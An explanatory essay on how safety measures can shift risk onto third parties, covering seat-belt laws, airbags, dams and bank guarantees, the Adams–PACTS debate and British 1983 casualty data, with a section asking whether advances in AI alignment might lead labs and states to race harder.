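# How safety measures can shift risk onto third parties, from roads and banks to AI labs and states

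## How protecting one party can endanger another

Risk displacement is an increase in some people's expected harm caused by a measure that protects someone else. The standard example is the seat belt, which makes a crash less likely to kill the driver. If the driver responds by going a little faster or braking a little later, crashes become more common, and pedestrians, who have no such protection and did not choose the risk, are in more danger. The driver may still be safer overall. Economists, engineers and lawyers have argued over cases like this for decades, mostly about cars, dams, medicines and banks, and the same concern now arises about artificial intelligence.

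The *protected actor* is the party whose own expected harm (harm weighted by its probability) a safety measure or guarantee reduces. On the road, this is the driver. A *third party*, or outsider, is someone whom the protected actor's conduct can hurt, but who doesn't get the protection and has no say in the decision. In road research, the usual outsiders are pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers call them *non-occupants*, meaning road users outside a car, whom a seat belt cannot protect. An *externality* is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Driving had an externality before seat belts, since drivers sometimes kill pedestrians. *Displacement* is a narrower term that covers only the extra harm the protection adds.

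*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because an action has become less likely to end in harm, while *moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. People often confuse the two terms. A seat belt reduces the driver's injuries, whereas fire insurance transfers the cost of a fire to the insurer without reducing the damage. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, trace "moral hazard" to the nineteenth-century insurance trade, where it could mean anything from arson for the insurance money to a customer's bad character. Economists later narrowed it to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer does not detect. Jebari and colleagues give the example of an owner who has no intention of starting a fire but skips an expensive fire protection system because the insurer would cover the loss.

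### Behaviour, physics and money

Harm can reach outsiders through changed behaviour, through physical transfer or through financial transfer.

Protection can change people's behaviour, as when a driver wearing a seat belt speeds up. Peltzman and Strong, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with the economist whose 1975 paper made the idea famous, explain that belts make a crash less likely to hurt drivers and so encourage more reckless driving. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, described similar cases, including one from Gilbert White's classic study of floods, which found that a large dam-building programme had encouraged people to settle on flood plains. The dams held back the frequent small floods, but when a big one came, it did more damage than floods had done before the programme.

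A driver who speeds up when wearing a seat belt may be judging correctly that a crash would now do them less harm, or may be overrating the belt. The economist W. Kip Viscusi calls the second case a "lulling effect", and Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, note how closely it resembles moral hazard. Pedestrians face more risk in both cases, so the difference matters mainly to the protected party. Someone who judges correctly gets something for the added risk, if only a shorter trip, whereas someone who overrates the protection can end up worse off than with none.

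How far behaviour can change also depends on the actor's *restraint*, the gap between the risk it takes now and the risk it would take if safety were no concern. A driver who already goes as fast as the engine allows has no restraint left, so a seat belt cannot lead them to drive faster.

Physical transfer of risk requires no change in behaviour. A heavier car protects its occupants but hits whatever it collides with harder, even if its owner drives exactly as before. Whipple's examples come from workplaces. If a city orders owners to reinforce masonry to protect passers-by from falling bricks, workers may die in falls from the scaffolding. In 1981 Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani analysed nine systems for controlling liquid and gas releases from French nuclear plants. In eight of them, the workers who installed or monitored the system took a larger radiation dose than the system spared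 the public, in two cases by a ratio of 400 to 1. These workers are not complete outsiders, though. Whipple points out that risk at work comes with different conditions of information, consent and pay, whereas pedestrians are not paid for the risk they face from heavier cars.

In a financial transfer, the loss stays the same size but a guarantor pays it. An ordinary insurer is not an outsider, because it agreed to the deal and can charge for the carelessness it expects, whereas taxpayers who stand behind a failing bank never agreed to cover its losses. The transfer happens even if the bank behaves just as it would have without the guarantee. Moral hazard can increase the guarantor's bill, because an actor who no longer pays for losses may take bigger gambles.

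### Risks that come back and risks that move

Most later writers classify such cases with a scheme from *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener. Graham and Wiener call the danger that a policy aims at the *target risk*, and any danger that the policy creates or raises a *countervailing risk*. They sort cases into four categories by whether the countervailing risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *Solar Radiation Modification* (2022), by Felgenhauer, Bala, Wiener and colleagues, restates these categories in a study of proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The examples here come from roads and from this literature.

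| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | *Risk offset*: belted drivers speed up and die in more crashes | *Risk substitution*: less chlorine in tap water means less cancer and more infectious disease for those who drink it |
| **Different people** | *Risk transfer*: belted drivers speed up and kill more pedestrians | *Risk transformation*: police chase a suspect to prevent crime and a car kills a bystander |

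Airbags have harmed both the people they were meant to protect and others. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites US government counts published in 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, so some of the harm fell on the people they protected. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The children had not chosen the airbags, whose force and position suited adult bodies. Police chases can also endanger third parties. The paper cites press figures from California in 1994: 8,074 chases, 1,983 collisions and 39 deaths, 12 of them bystanders.

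Graham and Wiener argue that risks move to other people in this way partly because those people have an "omitted voice" in the decision. A driver, by contrast, can at least weigh a risk that comes back to the driver. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of their book, Esty (1996) uses economic terms to argue that a risk that falls on a forgotten group is an externality, which distorts decisions as any other unpriced harm does.

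Rascoff and Revesz object that this kind of analysis focuses on harmful side effects and overlooks beneficial ones. Tighter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. The objection seems right, and later versions of the framework allow for it. Felgenhauer and colleagues count "co-benefits" alongside countervailing risks, and Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener (2026), in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, describe comparing policies that may lower some risks while raising others or shifting them across populations. Outsiders can benefit too, as when better brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver. Researchers therefore have to measure, case by case, whether a given protection harms outsiders, helps them or leaves them unaffected. Wiener, who has collected many of these tradeoffs,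 warns that some claims about them are "no doubt exaggerated" and thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm overall.

### A worked example

A road safety measure can save lives overall and still cause some deaths. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, report that roughly 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 non-occupants (a category that includes motorcyclists) died on US roads each year between 1983 and 1997. Those two figures are real, but the rest of the example is invented.

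Suppose a new protection cuts occupant deaths per crash by 10% and does nothing for anyone outside the car. If driving doesn't change, occupant deaths fall from 35,000 to 31,500. If drivers relax and crashes rise by 5%, occupant deaths fall only to 35,000 × 0.90 × 1.05 = 33,075, and non-occupant deaths rise from 5,000 to 5,000 × 1.05 = 5,250. Total deaths are then 38,325, down 1,675 from before the protection.

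| Rise in crashes | Occupant deaths | Non-occupant deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the protection | 35,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 0% | 31,500 | 5,000 | 36,500 |
| 5% | 33,075 | 5,250 | 38,325 |
| about 9.6% | 34,521 | 5,479 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 34,650 | 5,500 | 40,150 |
| about 11.1% | 35,000 | 5,556 | 40,556 |

In Graham and Wiener's terms, the 5% row contains an offset of 1,575 deaths (33,075 minus 31,500) and a transfer of 250. Most of the harm from the extra crashes falls on the people with the protection. Total deaths still fall, which is a success, but the total doesn't show that 250 more people outside cars die.

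Total deaths stay below 40,000 until crashes have risen by about 9.6% (40,000/36,500 − 1). Occupants are safer than before until the rise reaches about 11.1% (1/0.9 − 1), but any rise in crashes increases non-occupant deaths. Between 9.6% and 11.1%, the protection increases total deaths, yet drivers still have a selfish reason to want it. If crashes rise by 10%, 350 fewer occupants and 500 more non-occupants die.

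The last row shows the outcome if drivers took back their whole safety gain as extra risk. *Risk homeostasis* is a hypothesis of this kind. It holds that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to the level they prefer. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distance-keeping during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes this from risk compensation, which requires only that one protective behaviour induces another that works against it. The study found at best partial compensation. Even partial compensation is enough to hurt outsiders in this example, because any increase in crashes harms them.

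The example assumes that the extra crashes are like the old ones. Non-occupant deaths would rise more steeply than crashes if faster cars also hit harder, and less steeply if the extra crashes happened mostly on motorways, where few people walk. The example also treats occupants and non-occupants as separate groups, though on real roads they are mostly the same people at different times. Someone who drives to work and walks to the shops is safer in the car and less safe on foot, and might well be safer overall across a lifetime. A person who never rides in a car faces only the added risk. This offset is also weaker between states, since the citizens of one country seldom live in another.

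### What would count as evidence

To show displacement, a researcher has to measure a rise in outsiders' harm and show that the protection caused it. Many findings that sound relevant do not do both. If drivers speed up after buckling their belts, that is compensation, but on an empty road it harms nobody else. A belt law might save fewer lives than engineers predicted because of an offset, or because belts work less well on the road than in the laboratory. A rise in non-occupants' share of deaths is not enough either. In the worked example, that share goes from 12.5% to 13.7% as soon as the protection arrives, and it stays at 13.7% whether crashes rise by 5%, by 10% or not at all.

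Road researchers look at non-occupant deaths to separate two possible effects of seat belts, as Cohen and Einav explain. Belts help car occupants survive crashes but may also make drivers careless, and occupant deaths reflect both effects. Belts can affect pedestrians only by changing how people drive, so if belts make drivers careless, belt use should increase non-occupant deaths.

Causation is harder to establish. Drivers are more likely to buckle up when conditions are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't make drivers less careful. A study could also miss an effect as small as the 250 extra deaths in the example, which would average about five a year in each of the fifty states and the District of Columbia.

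Physical and financial transfers call for other measurements. Heavy cars may not change the number of crashes, so the relevant measure is harm to outsiders per crash. When taxpayers cover a guarantee, the payout is already displacement, but finding out whether the guarantee also made the actor reckless requires estimating what the losses would have been without it. Rare disasters are a problem for every kind of test. People on White's flood plains could have concluded from years of dry ground that the dams had made them safer, while the expected damage from the next great flood went up.

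### The question about AI

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developer or operator intends. *Loss of control* means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. An advance in alignment makes loss of control less likely for any given system, and in that respect protects the lab that builds it and the state that relies on it. Would labs and governments that feel protected take more risk, by building faster, testing less or handing more decisions to their systems, and would the added risk fall on people who had no say?

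According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in reducing them. Countries face a similar trade-off between speed and safety, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable measures. At least one formal result suggests that better alignment could make this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. In the model, low risk sustains perpetual racing, while high risk rules it out. This result is theoretical and is not based on observations of real firms.

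The comparison with seat belts is also imperfect. A belt does not protect pedestrians, but an AI system that stays under its developers' control is less likely to harm outsiders as well as the developers. If the 10% protection in the road example had also covered people outside the car, crashes could have risen by 11.1% before outsiders were worse off. On the other hand, alignment with a developer's intentions does not help people whom the developer means to harm or does not much care about. For accidents, then, outsiders end up worse off only if extra risk-taking outweighs the protection they share, and AI has no equivalent of the road death statistics from which to work that out.

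## Three views on who pays for added protection

Writers disagree about whether a safety measure that protects one group harms others. Some think it usually does. Others think outsiders come to little harm, because people hardly change their behaviour and many measures protect bystanders as well. A third view is that the effect depends on who has to cover the losses, so the same protection can endanger outsiders under one set of rules and not under another. A person can hold one of these views about roads and a different one about banks or AI.

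### Outsiders pay

In Sam Peltzman's theory, driving fast saves time, and part of what drivers give up in return is their own safety. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so fast driving becomes less dangerous for drivers and they tend to do more of it. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that US safety rules had plausibly reduced the losses from an accident by more than the market would have, and that drivers had responded by taking more risk.

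In this theory, as *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarises it, drivers have a "demand for risk" that depends on how intensely they drive. That intensity depends on how much they want to earn and what they expect to lose in a crash. It includes more than speed; for example, Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* mentions later studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely.

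A driver who buckles up and then hurries a little need not be foolish, since they get home sooner at a risk they find acceptable. But drivers take a pedestrian's injuries into account only as far as the law or their conscience makes them. Peltzman told Strong that regulation forbids people from doing what they otherwise would but "doesn't take the basic incentive away". Peltzman has never opposed wearing belts, and now calls the 1975 statistics primitive. Peltzman says the critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the response.

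The British geographer John Adams used a similar theory to argue that Britain's seat belt law was unfair. In *Repeal the Seat Belt Law*, Adams (2013) wrote that the law had shifted the burden of risk from the best protected people, who were inside cars, to the most vulnerable people outside them. In *Pater knows best?*, Adams (2013) attributed this effect to perception, because both the belt and the publicity about how many lives it saves make drivers feel safer. He argued that Parliament could force drivers to buckle up but couldn't make them want to be safer than they already chose to be. If Adams is right about perception, the measures most dangerous to people outside the car are those that drivers notice and believe to be more protective than they are.

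Asked for practical ways to make London's roads safer, Adams replied that safety measures can simply move accidents around, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor. For example, if the government banned motorcycles, Hells Angels might switch to cars, drive them the same way and cause greater havoc. A sympathetic reader of Davis's *Death on the Streets* (1992) imagined a law banning seat belts for a day, and expected drivers to protect themselves by changing how they drove.

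Adams also thinks that death counts miss part of the harm. Adams (2008) writes in *Seat Belts* that British policy has kept people away from traffic with guardrails, underpasses and warnings, and that frightened parents have stopped letting children out alone. A street can have no pedestrian deaths because people are too afraid to walk there. This makes the claim harder to refute, since a fall in deaths could mean safer driving or fewer people on foot. Researchers can separate the two only if they also measure how much people walk and cycle.

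In AI, the equivalent claim is that a new alignment technique lets developers race harder at the same risk. Suppose a lab tolerates a certain chance of disaster and slows down when its next system would exceed it. If a technique halves the danger of each system, the lab can build a more capable one, or release it sooner, until the danger is back at the tolerated level and the public is no safer than before. Some people who make this argument add that unreliability discourages misuse, because a government that wants AI for mass surveillance, or a company that wants it for manipulative advertising, has less use for a system that makes obvious mistakes.

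If a lab raced harder but the risk stayed the same, that alone wouldn't leave outsiders worse off. They would be worse off if the lab overrated the safety technique, or if the extra speed caused harms the technique doesn't address, such as surveillance.

### Outsiders are mostly unharmed

A person can accept that people respond to risk and still think they respond little to most safety measures. A seat belt matters only in a crash, and few trips involve one. A driver in a hurry is more likely to be thinking about traffic and the police than about the chance of surviving a collision. Slate's *The insidious idea about "safety" that keeps putting us in danger* reports that tests of risk compensation usually give ambiguous results, or that the hypothesis "fails spectacularly". According to Adams's *Myth Inflation*, in 2007 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body,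 denounced everyone who used risk compensation to cast doubt on seat belts.

In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell accepts that many studies have found little or no compensation, including some that followed up Peltzman's work, but he gives two reasons not to dismiss the idea. The first is a well-known thought experiment in which the law bans seat belts and every steering wheel has a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. People would obviously drive more carefully. The second is that drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer, to change their habits and to press for higher speed limits, so a study of the first year or two could miss most of the effect.

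The spike shows that drivers respond to danger when it is large and right in front of them. A seat belt changes the danger much less, and less visibly, so people who think drivers respond only slightly to belts can accept the spike example without changing their minds. Delay is a better objection, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because cars, roads and drinking habits change too over ten or twenty years, and a researcher may struggle to isolate the belt's effect.

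Many safety measures, such as better brakes, prevent accidents, so they protect bystanders too. Drivers can cancel this gain by taking more risks. According to Adams in *Seat belts*, insurers noticed that drivers with anti-lock brakes had just as many accidents as before, but of the kind that high-performance cars have. Even so, pedestrians are worse off only if the added risk outweighs the protection they get from better brakes. Seat belts give pedestrians no protection to offset any added risk.

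People who are optimistic about alignment compare it to brakes, because control over an AI system protects outsiders too. They argue that if the worst outcome is human extinction, developers have their own reasons to be careful, since they would die as well, and any recklessness would come mainly from misjudging the danger. This argument is good but incomplete, because a developer would bear only one person's share of the loss but would get most of the profit and prestige of being first.

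One reader replied to Trammell's post that compensation requires "meaningful restraint" by labs, and saw little of it at the time. If developers are already going about as fast as they can, a new safety technique can't make them go faster, so it simply reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought restraint might well grow once systems offered enormous rewards along with serious danger. The amount of restraint therefore has to be checked again as the technology changes. Where there is no restraint, outsiders are already exposed to nearly all the risk that developers can create.

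The same reader argued that much safety research helps even when labs are holding back. When several developers disagree about how dangerous a system is, the least worried one will press ahead. Research that gives them a shared understanding of the risk makes such an outlier less likely. Trammell welcomed this point and said worry about risk compensation could be a reason to keep safety work focused on research of this kind.

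Another objection to the pessimists is that if people reliably cancelled out protection, most safety work in most fields would have done more harm than good, which seems plainly false. This counts against the idea that compensation usually wipes out the whole benefit. It is a weaker objection to the idea that protection shifts risk onto outsiders, because they can lose even while total deaths fall.

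### It depends on who bears the loss

People who put incentives first think that whether belts or alignment techniques endanger outsiders depends on what other costs the user has to pay. In an invented example, hurrying saves a driver £10 worth of time a month but adds £12 to pedestrians' expected costs. It also adds £12 to the driver's own expected injury costs without a belt, or £6 with one. A driver who hurries whenever the personal cost is below £10 will hurry only with a belt, and not even then if they also have to pay the pedestrians' costs.

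| Situation | Cost of hurrying to the driver | Does the driver hurry? |
|---|---|---|
| No belt, no liability to pedestrians | £12 | No |
| Belt, no liability | £6 | Yes |
| Belt, full liability | £18 | No |
| Belt, full liability, insurer pays all of it for a fixed premium | £6 | Yes |
| Belt, full liability, insurer pays half | £12 | No |

The last four rows have the same belt, but it shifts risk onto pedestrians in only two of them. This fits Peltzman's theory well, because a belt reduces what a driver risks by hurrying, and liability can increase it again.

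The insured driver in the fourth row is a case of moral hazard. *On the Road Again*, a paper on traffic deaths and compulsory car insurance, traces two partial remedies to Arrow and Pauly. The insurer can leave part of the loss with the customer or watch the customer more closely. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1979 that the best amount of cover lies between partial and full. Customers then have some reason to be careful and some protection from ruin.

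Who pays depends on the legal rule as well as the insurance. Under negligence law, a driver pays only for failing to take reasonable care. In the usual reading of a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a driver fails to take reasonable care by skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In the example, slowing down costs £10 and spares pedestrians £12 of harm, so a driver who hurries is negligent. If the belt instead leads the driver to make more trips, each of them careful, pedestrians face more risk but the driver owes them nothing. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, so the driver would also pay for any harm caused on the extra trips.

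Adams comes close to this position on banks, objecting to who collects the winnings and who covers the losses. Adams attacks the seat belt law and, in the same collection of posts, blames the deregulation of British finance for letting bankers set up pay schemes that rewarded them for gambling with other people's money.

Applied to AI, the argument is that safety research gives labs better techniques but no obligation to use them. If a technique slows development, a cautious lab that adopts it may fall behind a reckless one that doesn't. The same technique might protect the public if the law required every lab to use it. Much depends on whether anyone can enforce such a law and whether a lab could pay for the worst harm it might cause. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so even strict liability adds nothing to its costs for harm beyond that amount.

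### May a measure save drivers at the cost of fewer pedestrians?

If belts do kill some outsiders, the moral question remains whether saving more drivers justifies those deaths. Adams argued about this for years with the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a British road safety body that an MP had set up as part of the campaign for compulsory belts. In 2007 he called for repeal of the belt law in the statistics magazine *Significance*. Richard Allsop and others, including PACTS's executive director, Robert Gifford, replied in the same magazine in 2008, and Adams pressed Gifford in a series of open letters in 2009.

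Allsop, Gifford and their co-authors accepted that the seat-belt law did harm, but still defended it. Adams quotes their findings in *Second open letter to Executive Director of PACTS*. The fall in deaths and injuries in cars was "appreciably offset by extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists", with a net saving of 164 lives in the law's first year. They argued that safety policy would be severely limited if it rejected every measure that saves more people in one group than it kills in another. Belts weren't unusual in this respect, though the contrast between the groups was perhaps sharper than for many other measures. Some of the harm from riskier driving also fell on people in cars.

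Adams thought this was indefensible. The 2008 letter appealed to cost-benefit analysis, which according to Adams counts a change as an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Nobody can compensate a dead cyclist, so the law fails that test. But this standard, which economists call the Pareto criterion, is stricter than the one cost-benefit analysts use. It would block nearly every public decision, including repeal of the law if the law saves even one motorist who wouldn't otherwise buckle up. Analysts usually require only that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Adams's simpler complaint, that the law is "unfair", is unaffected by this correction.

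Adams also quotes John Stuart Mill against forcing people to be safer than they choose to be. This is hard to reconcile with the concern for cyclists, because Mill objected to coercing people for their own good, and a driver who speeds up endangers others. If wearing a belt makes drivers speed up, pedestrians are in just as much danger from a driver who buckles up voluntarily as from one who is forced to. That danger is a better argument for controlling speed than for making belts optional.

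Adams tested the principle behind PACTS's defence by asking Gifford to consider an organ lottery, in which the state picks healthy people at random and gives their organs to patients who need them. One person's heart and liver could save two lives, a slightly better ratio than the one Adams attributed to the belt law, and adding the kidneys would save four. Adams asked why the state should not hold the lottery if a good ratio of lives saved to lives lost is enough.

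The analogy fails in one important respect, because the lottery saves patients by killing donors, while a belt saves a driver whether or not any pedestrian dies. Many people, Kantians especially, think using someone's death as a means is much worse than causing a death as a side effect. Ambulances are a closer comparison. They drive fast to save patients and occasionally hit somebody, and most people accept this but expect sirens, training and some limit on speed.

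In another respect, the lottery is fairer than the belt law, because every healthy person has the same chance of losing and anyone might one day need a heart. If Adams is right about the belt law's effects, its risk keeps falling on people who walk and cycle, some of whom never ride in a car. Robert Davis, who supported Adams on the website of the Road Danger Reduction Forum (*Oh no, not seat belts again…*, 2009), added that these road users do the least harm to others, and he reminded the doctors who campaign for such laws of their rule "First, do no harm".

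So the lottery shows that a favourable ratio alone can't settle whether the belt law is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the law amounts to killing pedestrians for the benefit of drivers. According to a Jotwell review, the legal scholar Oberdiek makes a related objection to writers who treat cost-benefit balancing as the only sensible way to decide which risks people may impose. A government can also require belts and slow the traffic to protect pedestrians, whereas nobody can take a donor's heart and spare the donor. If the government could prevent the extra deaths cheaply and doesn't, the number of drivers saved does little to excuse that failure.

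Gifford's reply to Adams pointed in this direction. In a passage that Adams quotes, Gifford wrote that PACTS must try to make every class of road user safer and tackle the disproportionate risk to those least able to protect themselves. Adams asked again whether the measure was justified so long as it killed fewer pedestrians and cyclists than the motorists it saved. Gifford had not answered by the final letter, in which Adams noted that Gifford hadn't denied holding this view. His silence is weak evidence of what PACTS believed, but PACTS certainly continued to support seat belts, and its later *Seat belts briefing* calls the penalty for not wearing one inadequate.

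### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Seat belt laws are the most direct test of Peltzman's and Adams's claims. The test is whether deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose when the laws came in, and whether the laws caused any rise. Another open question is how much of the safety that heavy vehicles give their occupants comes from putting other people at greater risk.

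For banks, we need to know who covered the losses when protected banks failed, and whether the guarantee had led those banks to take more risk. The question for states, which have no insurer and few courts above them, is whether governments expose foreign populations to more harm when they feel safe from retaliation or when their own soldiers face little danger.

For AI labs, the disagreement is about how much they are holding back for the sake of safety, and whether an advance in alignment would lead them to hold back less. When the advance belongs to one state, it also matters whether it protects other populations and how rival governments respond. If outsiders do bear added risk in any of these fields, the remaining question is whether liability, insurance or regulation can make the people who create that risk bear its cost, even when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

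## Whether seat belt laws killed pedestrians and cyclists

If belt laws make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die after the laws take effect, because belts can affect them only by changing how people drive.

Seat belts may also give people outside the car a little protection. In a 1986 Commons debate in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the MP Norman Miscampbell pointed out that a belted driver stays behind the wheel after a glancing blow and can still steer away from other people. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, suggested in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter now on the website Science Serving Society, that fastening a belt may make some drivers more careful by reminding them that they could crash. Either effect would reduce non-occupant deaths and could hide some increase in careless driving. Non-occupant deaths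 also depend on how many people are out walking and cycling, and Cohen and Einav had no state-by-state data on that.

### How big a rise to expect

Leonard Evans used a simple formula to relate the safety gain that engineers expect to the gain that actually occurs:

actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

If drivers don't respond to the measure, f is 0. If they take back the whole benefit as extra risk, f is −1.

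Evans calculated the expected change for American belt laws in another chapter, *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991). He assumed that a belt prevents 41% of the deaths that would otherwise occur among its wearers, and he allowed for cautious people buckling up first. Unbelted drivers were about 53% more likely to crash than belted ones, so the people a law persuades first tend to be safer than the holdouts, and belting them saves fewer lives than belting the holdouts would.

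Belt use typically rose from about 16% to 45% when an American state passed a belt law. On these assumptions, deaths among the people covered should have fallen by 9.7%. Studies that combined data from the states estimated falls of 6% to 9%. If the true figure was 7% and compensation caused the whole shortfall, f was about −0.28 and crashes rose by about 3% (0.930 ÷ 0.903). Evans thought it more likely that the surveys overstated belt use, because observers count belts in daylight and fewer people wear them at night. He put f between −0.1 and 0.2.

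So if American drivers did compensate, they probably added only a few percent to non-occupant deaths. An increase that small is hard to detect, because an average state had roughly 100 of the country's 5,000 or so non-occupant deaths a year, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size up or down by about 10%.

### Peltzman's 1975 estimates

Peltzman's study tested the federal rules of the 1960s that made manufacturers install belts and other safety equipment, not a law requiring people to wear belts. No American state had such a law until December 1984. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to national death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the federal rules, and used it to predict the rates for 1966 to 1972. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman found no such saving, because total deaths were close to what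 the model predicted. Fewer occupants and more pedestrians died than predicted, as the theory implies. But this pattern appeared only in the national figures over time, not when Peltzman compared states.

In a forecast of this kind, anything else that changed after 1965 counts as an effect of the rules. Belts are also unlikely to have changed how people drove at the time, because few people wore them. Leonard Evans puts American belt use at about 14% from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. If drivers were responding to the new equipment, most were responding to something other than a fastened belt.

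In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Leon Robertson examined the study's assumptions, model and data and judged its conclusions unwarranted. He argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the safety standards reduced deaths, and that the theory of driver behaviour had no empirical support. Peltzman later called the study's statistics primitive, which seems fair. The study gave later researchers a good hypothesis, but a single national data series could not confirm it.

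### Britain in 1983

Britain offered a much sharper test, because belt use more than doubled almost immediately. From 31 January 1983, drivers and front-seat passengers in cars and light vans had to wear belts. According to the transport minister David Mitchell in Hansard, no more than 40% of them wore belts before 1983, and about 95% did as soon as the law came in. Blakemore's *Trial Goes Full Circle* quotes a government report that belt use rose from about 50% to 97% on motorways, and from 25–30% to 90% on minor roads in built-up areas, where drivers are more likely to meet people on foot. The police barely had to enforce the law, bringing only 7,262 prosecutions in the first eleven months.

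The government asked two statisticians at the London School of Economics, Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, for an independent analysis. In *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (1986), they used monthly figures to model the trend and seasonal pattern in casualties for each group of road users, then estimated how far casualties departed from that pattern when the law took effect. Leonard Evans reports their estimates for deaths, and for deaths and serious injuries combined.

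| Road user | Deaths | Deaths plus serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | −18% | −23% |
| Front-seat passengers | −25% | −30% |
| Rear-seat passengers | +27% | +3% |
| Pedestrians | +8% | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | +13% | +5% |

The death figures look like risk displacement, but adding serious injuries mostly removes that pattern. The rise in rear-seat deaths was highly statistically significant, and the rises in pedestrian and cyclist deaths were borderline. None of the three changes was significant in the combined figures, which mainly reflect injuries because serious injuries far outnumber deaths.

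Harvey and Durbin were reluctant to blame driver behaviour, because careless driving should have injured more people as well as killing more. In a passage that an MP read to the Commons, they called the rise in rear-seat deaths an "unexplained mystery". But their reasoning overlooks that deaths can rise while the combined count of deaths and serious injuries stays flat. If drivers hit the same number of pedestrians at higher speed, some who would have survived with serious injuries die instead. Faster driving should also turn some slight injuries into serious ones, though, so the flat combined count for pedestrians is still evidence against a large change in driver behaviour.

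Opponents of the law said the injury figures were unreliable. According to one MP, the British Medical Association had told a parliamentary committee that 70% of injuries to cyclists went unreported, and that "serious" could mean anything from a broken finger to total paralysis. Bad records add noise, but they would hide a rise in injuries only if reporting got worse in 1983, and nobody in the debate offered evidence that it had.

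The rear-seat figure probably has little to do with driving. Rear passengers didn't have to wear belts, so people who disliked belts could move to the back. Evans found this explanation convincing, partly because a 27% rise in severe crashes could only have accompanied an 18% fall in driver deaths if belts prevented roughly 55% of deaths among wearers. He estimated that they prevented 41%.

Similar arithmetic supports the compensation theory better when applied to pedestrians. Evans's formula predicts a 26% fall in front-seat deaths when belt use rises from 40% to 90%, whereas Harvey and Durbin's estimates average 20%. If extra crashes caused the whole difference, crashes rose by about 8% (0.80 ÷ 0.74), which matches the estimated rise in pedestrian deaths. The match could easily be a coincidence, because lower belt use at night or a small error in the 41% would also explain the difference.

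### Cars compared with lorries

Some of the best evidence for displacement in Britain comes from comparing vehicles the law covered with vehicles it didn't. The MP Gary Waller told the Commons that cars and light vans had killed more cyclists and pedestrians since the law, while heavy goods vehicles had not. He quoted Harvey and Durbin as finding "strong evidence of a substantial increase" in cyclists killed in accidents with cars, and put the rise at about 40%. Lord Monson described the same pattern in deaths and serious injuries in a Lords question (Hansard, 1985), comparing the 24 months after the law with the 24 months before.

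Comparing cars with lorries accounts for a possible rise in cycling, which should have led lorries to hit more cyclists too. But the comparison needs figures for how far each type of vehicle travelled, because cars will hit more cyclists if car traffic grows faster than lorry traffic. Casualty numbers were also changing for reasons unrelated to seat belts. The government report that Blakemore quotes found significant increases among people inside buses, coaches and heavy goods vehicles, which it could not readily link to the law.

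A ministerial answer in Hansard (1985) reported that cars had killed or seriously injured 5% more pedestrians and 19% more cyclists, while deaths and serious injuries among people in cars had fallen by 19%. These were raw counts, with no allowance for trends or traffic. Scott and Willis (1985), government researchers who did allow for trends, estimated in *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* that the law had saved around 500 front-seat occupants in its first year, and found no convincing evidence of extra danger to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Another paper, *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain*, attributed the changes among other road users to normal seasonal and annual fluctuations.

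Adams relies on a weaker comparison, the ratio of pedestrian and cyclist deaths to car occupant deaths. It rose from 0.81 in 1982 to 1.00 in 1983, and Adams takes this as a sign that the law was killing pedestrians and cyclists. But the rise mostly reflects the lives that belts saved in cars. A 19% fall in car occupant deaths would produce all of it without any extra pedestrian or cyclist deaths (0.81 ÷ 0.81 = 1.00).

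### The breath test

Britain also tightened its drink-driving laws in 1983. The same Act of Parliament brought in compulsory belts, new rules for learner motorcyclists, heavier drink-driving penalties and evidential breath testing, which let the police use a machine's reading as proof in court (Broughton 1990, *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data*). The breath tests began in May, three months after the belt law. Broughton estimated that these measures together saved 490 lives in the year after the Act took effect.

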